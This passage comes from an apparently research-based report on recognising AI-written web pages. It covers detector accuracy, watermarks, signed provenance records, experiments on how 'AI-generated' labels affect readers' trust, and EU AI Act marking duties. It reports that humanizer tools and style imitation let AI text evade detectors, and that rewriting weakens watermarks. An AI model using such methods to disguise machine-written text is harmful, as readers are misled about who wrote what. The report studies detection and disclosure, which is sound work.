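Models have only recently become good at recognising machine-generated prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified whether the prose was human or AI 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was correct 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was correct 94% of the time. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83%. These figures give equal weight to each combination of human or AI prose and human or AI ideas.

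The datasets are public, so the models might have been trained on them. Desai and colleagues therefore tested two models on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training ended. The models' accuracy on prose was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than on older fiction.

The near-perfect agreement on the benchmarks didn't carry over to new pages, which are the kind an assistant would be checking. Out of 1,000 American news articles from November 10 and 11, 2026, Pangram classified 188 as AI and 812 as human. Carbon flagged only 78% of the 188, and 0.5% of the 812. Another leading model flagged all 188, but also 5% of the 812. Nobody knows which articles were AI-written, so the disagreements may be Pangram's errors or the other models'.

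Models could also be judging texts by the dates in them, since nothing written in 2015 can be by ChatGPT. To test this, the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For each of the three leading models they tested, at most four verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same text twice. But dates did seem to mislead Claude Opus 5.5 on some human texts that a model had rewritten. It normally judged the prose of such texts correctly 80% of the time, but only 35% when its explanation cited an early date. The experiment only moved dates forward, so it doesn't show what would happen if a publisher backdated a page.

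Cost limits how an assistant could use either method. At list prices, Pangram costs about 38 cents for a document of average length and GPT-6.1 Sol about 3 cents. Checking nine cited pages would add roughly $3.40 to each answer with Pangram, or 24 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. It would be more sensible for a search company to check each page once, when indexing it, and store the result.

A prompted model can sometimes also identify which company's model wrote a text. Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This could help an assistant find sources it wrote itself, but the method is imprecise. Opus 5.5 never identified the exact model for texts by models released in 2026. It also attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Kimi's makers had trained it on Claude's output.

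### Edited text and borrowed ideas

Much of the text on the web mixes human and AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. By that standard, Carbon classified the prose correctly in 81% of such texts. The researchers didn't score Pangram on them because it labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

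Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured what happens to a person's text after a model reworks it. They used 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each. For the lightest revision, the model was given only the abstract and asked to improve the prose, and for the heaviest, it wrote a new abstract from the article.

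Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from before ChatGPT. After the lightest rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch.

A flag on a rewritten abstract is correct about the prose, because a model chose much of the wording, but it would be wrong if the assistant took it to mean that a model did the research. The prompt also told the model to make the text sound more human and to change at least something, which is more than a grammar check. A pharmacist's page about drug interactions would probably be flagged less often if a model had only fixed the commas, since He and Govindan's classifier rarely flagged text that a model had only polished.

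Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on the recent abstracts before any rewriting. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, which they take as a sign that detectors work unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts from political science and theology, so scholars in those fields have probably taken up AI writing tools faster, unless their style changed a great deal in ten years.

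The reverse case, in which a person writes up a model's ideas, is the hardest to test. Desai and colleagues had only 50 examples, all short stories that people had written in their own words. Carbon recognised the ideas as AI in 31 of them, Google's smaller Gemini 4 Argon in 15, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 49. In their explanations, the models cited an openly stated moral as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones. Neither clue would help much with an article about the best films of all time that a person wrote using a list from ChatGPT.

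### Humanizers and imitation

All these rates are for text that nobody tried to disguise. Humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions of their abstracts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed between 96% and 98.5% of them. The tool had made the texts longer and used fewer long or academic words.

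This test used one humanizer, on one setting, against a version of Pangram that the company has since replaced. Detector makers can train on the output of known humanizers, and humanizer makers can adjust in turn, so the rate could rise or fall a lot. The researchers also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, which would matter much more than style on a page about drug doses.

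A publisher can sometimes evade detectors without a special tool. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detector Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29%, and Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's imitations of scientists.

Karr and colleagues point out that honest students who polish their own work are therefore more likely to be flagged than cheats who use a humanizer. Assistants would have the same problem with websites. The pharmacist who openly had a model tidy her notes would be trusted less, while a content farm that paid for a humanizer would pass as human. Few content farms have had much reason to pay for one so far, so the miss rate in the Northwestern audit could rise if assistants began to act on flags.

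### Writers in a second language

The common objection that detectors discriminate against people writing in a second language was a fair criticism of early detectors. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording, or low perplexity, as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words in predictable ways.

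Newer evidence doesn't show this bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no applicants in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when any flag would have been a false alarm. They found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. Desai and colleagues' collection includes 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram's result of no false alarms apparently covers them too.

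Discounting flagged text could still affect these writers more. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If the same holds for websites, an assistant that discounted flagged pages would often be discounting people who had used a model to improve their English, even if every flag correctly identified machine-generated wording.

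Much less is known about recognising machine-generated text in languages other than English. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false positive count because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. An assistant will come across many translated pages, and it isn't obvious whether a faithful machine translation of a doctor's article should count as machine-generated.

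### Can readers tell?

If readers could recognise AI text themselves, an assistant would have less reason to label it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Can Humans Tell*, 2026) had 1,054 people rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The participants' ratings were no better than chance. Text from each of six models scored close to the middle of the scale on average, including text from models small enough to run on a laptop.

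The experiment is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of participants. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so fewer than fifty of the 2,318 judgments were of human text. The published figures are also inconsistent, because if each person rated at least five fragments, as Loth and colleagues state, there should be at least 5,270 judgments. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to current AI writing, which could be harder to recognise or more familiar to readers.

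Some people do better. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 essays, and compared their ratings with GPTZero's labels. Given one essay labelled AI and one labelled human, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and two colleagues, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing spot AI text accurately.

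So practice seems to help. But most users of an assistant have less practice than an admissions officer, and they usually see only the assistant's summary of a page. They are unlikely to notice that a source was machine-generated unless the assistant tells them.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets the company behind a model recognise that model's text. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, green and red, before the model picks each word. The division depends on the previous word, so it keeps changing. The model is then made slightly more likely to pick green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

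If a text has n words and G of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

About half the words in a human text should be green, so a text of 200 words should have about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. The false positive rate is therefore known in advance, at least in theory, whereas the makers of a detector have to estimate theirs from samples.

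Rewriting weakens the watermark. Suppose a person or another model changes half of the word choices in a 200-word text, and the new words are green only half the time. The text then has about 120 green words, and one human text in 350 would have that many. A 2,000-word text rewritten to the same extent would have about 1,200 green words, far more than chance would produce. A recognisable watermark can therefore survive a good deal of editing in long pages but not in short ones.

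A watermark also requires text that could have been worded differently. When a model gives the chemical name of Zofran or copies a warning from a drug label, only one wording is right, so there is nowhere to put the pattern. Watermarking also works only for models whose makers take part. Google announced a scheme called SynthID for Gemini's text in 2024, but someone who downloads an open model can run it without a watermark, even where the law requires one.

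Watermarks might be most useful to an assistant for recognising text generated by its own company's models, including self-authored pages like those that led to collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations. A company that watermarked its model's output could find many of these pages without help from competitors or publishers, and without revealing the watermark key.

### Signed records

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. When someone creates or edits a file, the software can attach a record of what it did, including whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. A browser or search engine can then check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since.

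Loth and colleagues recommend such records as a more scalable alternative to relying on readers' judgment, though their experiment didn't test them. The records work best for photographs and video, because a camera can sign each file as it is captured. Text is more difficult because a person can paste a model's answer into a word processor, and the signed record would be accurate but show only that someone pasted it. Text also loses its record when someone copies it from a page. An assistant that extracts only the main text of each page would discard the record too, so its search system would have to check it first.

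A valid signature identifies someone who vouches for the text and its record, though either could still be false. A hospital, for example, could sign a page together with a statement that its pharmacist had reviewed it. None of the other methods can show who vouches for a page, and doing so would answer the objection that nobody takes responsibility for machine-generated text. A missing record means little as long as most pages from honest publishers lack one too.

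### What a flag is worth

In practice, then, an assistant will mostly have to rely on detectors. How far it can trust a flag depends on how common AI text is as well as on the detector. Let p be the share of pages that are AI-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 16% of cited pages are AI-written and that the detector catches 69% of them, as Pangram did on the seven reported sites. The table shows the results for 1,000 cited pages at three false positive rates.

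| False positive rate | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged pages that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110 | 1 | 99% | 6% |
| 1% | 110 | 8 | 93% | 6% |
| 10% | 110 | 84 | 57% | 6% |

Recent tests put Pangram and GPTZero in the top row or better, at least for unedited English. Someone who remembers the detectors of 2023 may have the bottom row in mind, where nearly half of all flags are wrong. (The 16% in the Northwestern audit was itself the share that Pangram flagged. If Pangram missed 31%, the true share was about 23%, and nearly 9% of the unflagged pages were AI-written.)

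Flags are less reliable where AI text is rare. Visokay and colleagues put its share near 6% on government and university sites, where a false positive rate of 1% would make 82% of flags correct rather than 93%. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 760 citations of human-written pages across a million answers with nine citations each.

Humanizers make both a flag and the absence of one less informative. If all 160 AI pages in the example had gone through a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would flag about 6. At a false positive rate of 1%, most flags would then be wrong. A page without a flag would still have a 15.6% chance of being AI-written, barely below the 16% the assistant started with.

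A detector can be right that a model shaped a page's wording even when the content came from a person. Suppose a model had rewritten 100 of the 840 human pages and the detector flagged 70 of them, roughly Pangram's rate for light rewrites. With a false positive rate of 0.1% on the other human pages, the detector would flag 181 pages in total. A model would have shaped the wording of all but one of these, but 39% would have content that came from a person.

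When one of the better detectors flags a page, an assistant can therefore tell the user that a model probably wrote or rewrote the text. The flag alone doesn't show that the claims came from a model, that nobody checked them, or that they are more likely to be false. If the assistant discounts the page because models tend to copy, it should discount it less than if it knew a model had supplied the content, and it shouldn't discount claims it can trace to a good source.

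An assistant can conclude much less from the absence of a flag. In the example, an unflagged page is about a third as likely to be AI-written as a page the assistant knows nothing about, and that holds only while few publishers disguise their text. The assistant should not describe an unflagged page as human-written, or treat two pages as independent because neither was flagged. If it needs to know that a person vouches for a claim, it has to look for evidence of that person.

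## What labels do to readers' trust

An assistant that recognises a machine-generated page could put "probably AI-generated" beside the link. Ideally, the label would help users trust accurate pages more than inaccurate ones, but it might just make them trust every labelled page less, accurate or not.

An experiment that includes both true and false texts can separate a label's effect on discernment from a penalty. Discernment is the gap between readers' average ratings of the true texts and the false ones, while a penalty is a fall in the average rating of all labeled texts.

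Suppose readers rate their trust in true pages at 7 out of 10 and in false pages at 5. If a label lowers both ratings by one point, the gap stays at 2. A label that prompts readers to check the pages might leave true ones at 7 and lower false ones to 3, which doubles the gap. If true and false pages are equally common, average trust falls by one point in both cases, so measuring only the average won't show which label helps readers distinguish true pages from false ones.

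Readers can be justified in trusting labelled pages less if those pages are wrong more often. But they would have to guess how much less to trust them, because they can't tell from the label how much more often such pages are wrong.

### Labels on news and arguments

In nearly all the experiments, the label is on the text a person is reading rather than on a source cited in an assistant's answer. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published a much-cited set of experiments on news headlines. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, even if it was true or written by a person. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that AI did all the work.

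Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that a label lowered accuracy ratings, in a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024 they read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a disclosure that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about online misinformation in general.

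The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short text about AI's growing use in news, so it may shrink as people get used to AI. At the time of the survey, just over half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. The experiment can't show whether the label affected how well readers tell true news from false, because it didn't include a false version of the article.

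Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that AI labels did not make messages significantly less persuasive. They gave 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

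Reading the argument raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This increase differed by 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed the label was true.

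A penalty as large as the British one would be about 4 points on this scale. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference in support, so they would probably have noticed it. The word "expert" in their label may have offset the penalty. Readers can also weigh the reasons in an argument for themselves, which may have reduced the label's effect. A label might have more effect on a bare statement that two drugs are safe together, which gives readers no reasons to weigh.

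People seem to trust authors less when they admit using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosure reduced trust because using AI seemed less legitimate, and it did so whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved. The experiments measured trust in the person or organisation rather than belief in a particular claim, so a hospital that discloses AI use could lose some trust even if readers still believe what its page says about a drug.

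### Sound and flawed reasoning

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) measured discernment, though for reasoning rather than facts. The researchers asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales.

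| Label | Logic of the flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label and averaged 3.84. The gap between sound and flawed comments was about 1.4 points without a label, 1.3 with the AI label, and only 0.5 with the human label. The AI label barely affected how well readers told sound comments from flawed ones, and it didn't lower their trust compared with no label. But readers who thought a person had written the comments were more accepting of bad reasoning. Readers who saw either of the first two labels in the table also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully.

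The effect, nearly a full point, is much larger than those in the other experiments on labels, so it is worth replicating. The participants had also just read an introduction to fallacies, which probably made them more critical than ordinary readers. Still, the result is a reason for assistants not to label pages "human-written" when a detector hasn't flagged them, even if the label is correct.

### AI-generated or AI-assisted

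The wording of an assistant's disclosure also matters. Nahar and colleagues found that people took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI's ideas refined by a person. Readers were about as lenient towards flawed comments with the first label as towards those labelled simply as human, and about as lenient towards those with the second as towards those labelled simply as AI. Readers apparently care more about who had the ideas than about who worded them.

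*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied labels on research summaries. Its 69 participants had a background in machine learning, and most had doctorates. They rated abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract was either the original, a version edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, or one the model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance.

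On a trust scale from −2 to 2, knowing the origin raised the average for human-written abstracts from 0.38 to 0.78 and for edited ones from 0.28 to 0.83. For fully generated abstracts, the average barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54. When the participants then saw all three versions, 55% of those who knew the origins preferred the edited one, while those who didn't know had no clear preference.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI use raises trust. But participants in their comparison group had to look for signs of AI, and their comments suggest that they read suspiciously, so the labels may have raised trust by removing a suspicion that the experiment had created. The study was also small, and it didn't test whether readers trusted accurate abstracts more than inaccurate ones.

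Readers' explanations suggest that some of the penalty has little to do with accuracy. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyses 929 comments from people who had just learned how much of a text AI had written. Some said the text had lost its warmth. Others doubted the author's expertise, and one thought AI should only be used to make the writing clearer. On a page about drug interactions, the author's expertise matters much more than warmth.

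According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research found that people correctly associate the label "AI Generated" with AI content, but take "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The paper also describes a comparison of ten label designs. All ten convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

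Detectors often can't distinguish text that AI generated from text that AI reworded, so an assistant's label would have to be something like "an AI model wrote or rewrote this text". None of these experiments tested such wording, and readers may well take it to mean that AI wrote the whole text.

### Pages without a label

If an assistant labels two of nine links, readers may also draw conclusions about the other seven. Research on fact-checking found an implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. However, those warnings were about disputed content, and it is less clear that people would take a missing AI label as a sign of accuracy.

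Readers would be wrong to infer much about a page's accuracy from a missing AI label. In the earlier example, 6% of unflagged pages were AI-written, compared with 16% of all cited pages. If, hypothetically, 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% on AI-written pages were false, then 5.8% of claims would be false on an average cited page and 5.3% on an average unflagged one.

People don't seem to assume that a person wrote unlabelled text when they see it by itself. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Readers in Nahar and colleagues' study were about as critical of unlabelled comments as of those labelled AI.

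Labelling only some links in a list could change that, because it tells readers that the list is a mixture. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also describes, people read Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Experiments that show each person a single text or a single kind of label may therefore underestimate how much a label lowers trust in a link, and they can't measure how it affects trust in the unlabelled links beside it.

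### Showing the evidence instead

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested an alternative that tells readers how well a text is supported instead of who wrote it. Each of 81 participants read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate, and others contained details the researchers had invented, such as a Chinese dynasty. Each text appeared alone, with an AI label, or with a panel showing the number of verified claims and a list of sources. Participants rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10.

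| Beside the text | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The AI label appears to have improved discernment, but the topics may be responsible. Without a label, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false texts were about silk and matcha. With the AI label, the true texts were about silk and matcha and the false text was about quantum computing. If readers found anything about quantum computing 1.08 points less believable and rated true texts 0.58 points above false ones, regardless of label, the gap between true and false texts would be exactly −0.50 without the label and 1.66 with it. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that an AI label helps.

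The panel's effect is too large for the choice of topics to explain easily. But the researchers gave every true text a high score and every false text a score near zero, so the result shows how much a perfectly accurate panel could help. They also tested software that calculates the score. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and adds up the websites that seem to match. Government, university and major news sites get full weight, most other sites get half, and Reddit gets a tenth. The software lowers the score if the model gives contradictory answers when asked the same question five times.

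On 200 answers from a model, 41 of them wrong, this score was not much better than chance. A randomly chosen correct answer had about a 53.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the score used only support from websites, the figure was 47%, partly because many websites repeat popular misconceptions. The formula also treats different websites as independent, even if they copied each other. Because it adds up support over all the claims, unsupported claims don't lower the score, so a page with ten supported claims would score the same if someone added ten invented ones.

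Other experiments suggest that easily visible evidence can help people tell true claims from false ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window with the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about data. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without any explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate. Together, these results suggest a wider gap between people's ratings of true and false claims, which a good label should produce.

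A model's explanation is a poor substitute for showing readers the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's answers when they saw passages from the source document, and more when they saw a model's explanation. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

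### How often people open sources

Disclosure is more useful if people then look at the source page. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a search page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no Overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The true rate for cited sources may be a little higher, because the researchers could match only the first three links and looked only at what people did next.

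People open more sources when they have a reason to. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions a fact-checking experiment in which participants opened at least one source 22 to 28% of the time. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) required 372 people writing a short essay with an assistant's help to cite at least four of its sources, but participants still opened fewer than one source per exchange.

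On average, participants shown a sidebar of source previews moved the mouse over them 33 times but clicked on a preview or citation fewer than three times. Most people would therefore see a label in the answer or a preview, but not one on the cited page. On a phone, an AI Overview may not show its sources until the user asks for more.

A link can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. An assistant that cites a machine-generated page therefore gains some credibility from the link, and labeling the page as machine-generated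 might remove some of it.

People say they check answers more often than these click rates suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verify answers at least sometimes. Only 14 said they always do. The survey and the browsing data don't necessarily conflict, because the most common way of checking was to look up more information online, and someone who checks one answer in fifty can also say they verify sometimes. In interviews for the same project, people described sources as crucial, but one said she probably wouldn't check them when in a rush.

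Opinions about disclosure also vary. Among Akpinar and colleagues' machine-learning specialists, 39% strongly supported disclosure, while 35% tended to disagree that authors should always disclose AI use. Nahar and colleagues' participants ranked having no label last and the two labels that put a human first at the top, even though they missed the most fallacies under those two. People can want to know who wrote a page and still judge it no better once they know.

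### How models respond to labels

An assistant's model may receive a label before any user sees it, for example if a search company attaches a detector's result to each page. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the models' ratings of the comments' logic did not differ significantly between any two labels.

The models ignored the labels, but they distinguished sound comments from flawed ones less well than people who saw no label. GPT-5.2 and Claude each rated sound comments 0.7 points higher than flawed ones, and Gemini rated them 1.2 points higher, compared with about 1.4 points for those people. The models did better only than people who believed a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance.

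Models do respond to information about sources in other tasks. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Xin Sun and others, also from 2026, which found that labels changed how trustworthy models judged a text to be. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models prefer some named sources to others, sometimes so strongly that the content makes no difference, and that simple instructions often fail to prevent this. Metales and colleagues' note about a shared source led one model to reject even true claims.

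A model can judge a fallacy from the text alone, without knowing who wrote it, but it may rely much more on the label when the text doesn't show whether a claim is true, such as a claim that two drugs are safe together. A company that passes labels to its model should therefore test them on claims like this, with both accurate and inaccurate pages, and measure discernment as it would for human readers.

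### Labels inside an assistant's answer

No published experiment seems to have had an assistant label some of its cited sources as AI-generated and then measured what users believed. The closest is Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots also included source icons, a confidence rating, or icons with a sentence, such as a warning that not all the sources agreed.

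People rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. Among people who saw a confidence rating or sentence, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The low-confidence signs lowered ratings of correct and wrong answers by similar amounts, so they didn't detectably help people tell the two apart. Source icons alone didn't significantly change perceived accuracy.

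The researchers assigned the high and low confidence ratings at random, so a rating contained no information about whether an answer was right. It could have helped only by making people think harder, and apparently it didn't. A real AI label might do better if machine-generated pages are wrong more often than human-written ones. Participants also saw screenshots, so they couldn't open any sources, and they had no personal stake in the answer. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

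In the missing experiment, participants would ask a working assistant questions, ideally ones they care about. The researchers would control whether the answer was right and whether the pages behind it were machine-generated. Some participants would see no labels, some "probably AI-generated" beside the relevant links, and others a note about the evidence, such as "six of these pages repeat the drug's label". The researchers would measure how much participants believed each claim, whether they opened the source and what they decided to do. They should also ask how much participants trust the unlabelled sources and the assistant itself, since users might trust the assistant more for being candid or less for relying on machine-generated pages.

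The labels should be wrong about as often as a real detector's, and the labelled pages should be inaccurate about as often as real ones. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the value of a label that no assistant could offer.

The experiment would also need many participants. Ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that spread and one answer rated per person, researchers would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.15 points, and about 4,500 to detect a 0.15-point change in the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers. Asking each person to rate several answers would reduce the number of people needed. It would also show whether people stop noticing the label, which could well happen because most answers with nine citations would probably cite at least one machine-generated page.

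## Rules and incentives for marking machine-generated pages

Assistants would need detectors less if AI-written pages carried reliable marks. Laws in the European Union, China and California now require marks on some AI-generated content. But California's law doesn't cover plain text, and the EU's lets publishers leave many AI-written pages unlabelled. Publishers also have a reason not to disclose that text is AI-written if assistants give disclosed AI text less weight.

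### Marks from the model's maker

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that supply AI systems (providers) and organisations that use them (deployers). OpenAI is a provider, and a health website that publishes ChatGPT's text is a deployer.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, and they must give people a way to detect it. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists search engines among the groups this rule should help. The rule also covers text that mixes human and AI writing, but not single words, image captions, source code or messages that only machines read.

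One exception for editing covers standard editing, which includes spelling and grammar correction, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. The other covers changes that don't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. A pharmacist could therefore have a model fix her commas without the text needing a mark, but a page the model wrote from her notes would need one. It is harder to tell from the Act's wording alone whether text needs a mark when a model rewords every sentence but keeps her meaning.

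The duty to mark machine-generated text began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, changed several of the AI Act's deadlines. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both groups should now be marking their text, but this does not add marks to pages generated before the deadline.

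Providers can choose among techniques such as watermarks, metadata, cryptographic signatures, and logs of what their models have written. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers have to combine several. For text, every option has drawbacks. Copying and pasting removes metadata, and rewriting weakens watermarks. A log would still work after pasting, because the provider could compare a page with its stored outputs, but other companies would have to send that provider every page they wanted to check.

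The European Commission wants detection tools to follow public standards so that anyone can run them, ideally on their own device. Until such standards exist for watermarks, each provider may offer its own tool, as long as it works with the others. An assistant that retrieves nine pages by unknown models might have to run several companies' tools on each page. Providers also don't have to record a text's history.

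A code of practice sets out steps for complying with these rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, but according to Paul Weiss, companies that don't sign it have to justify their own methods to regulators.

### Labels from the publisher

Deployers have a narrower duty, which is to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, about how diets affect a disease. A page on whether two drugs are safe together would presumably count too, since the guidelines list public health and consumer safety as matters of public interest. Novels and most advertising don't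 count. A list of the best restaurants in San Francisco probably wouldn't count either, although Druck and Smith found that ChatGPT cites more AI text for comparisons like that than for general advice.

Readers must be able to see the label without special tools, but publishers don't have to put it in a format that software recognises. An assistant could usually read a label written as a sentence in the article, but it might miss an icon, or a notice that its retrieval system strips out along with the menus.

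A publisher can omit the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Under the Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling correction, cursory sign-off or automated review isn't enough. If a model makes a substantive change afterwards, the exemption lapses. The public must also be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

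The provider's mark and the publisher's label therefore give an assistant different information. If everyone obeyed the law, a label on a health page would often mean that nobody qualified had checked it, although some publishers would label reviewed pages too. A mark would mean only that a model had produced the wording. A hospital could lawfully publish a marked but unlabelled page if its pharmacist had reviewed it. An assistant that discounted pages for being marked, rather than for being labelled, would discount the hospital's page despite the review.

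The Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but none of these duties obliges an assistant to tell users that a source is AI-written. Nor does the assistant's own answer need the public-interest label if only the person who asked can see it.

### China and California

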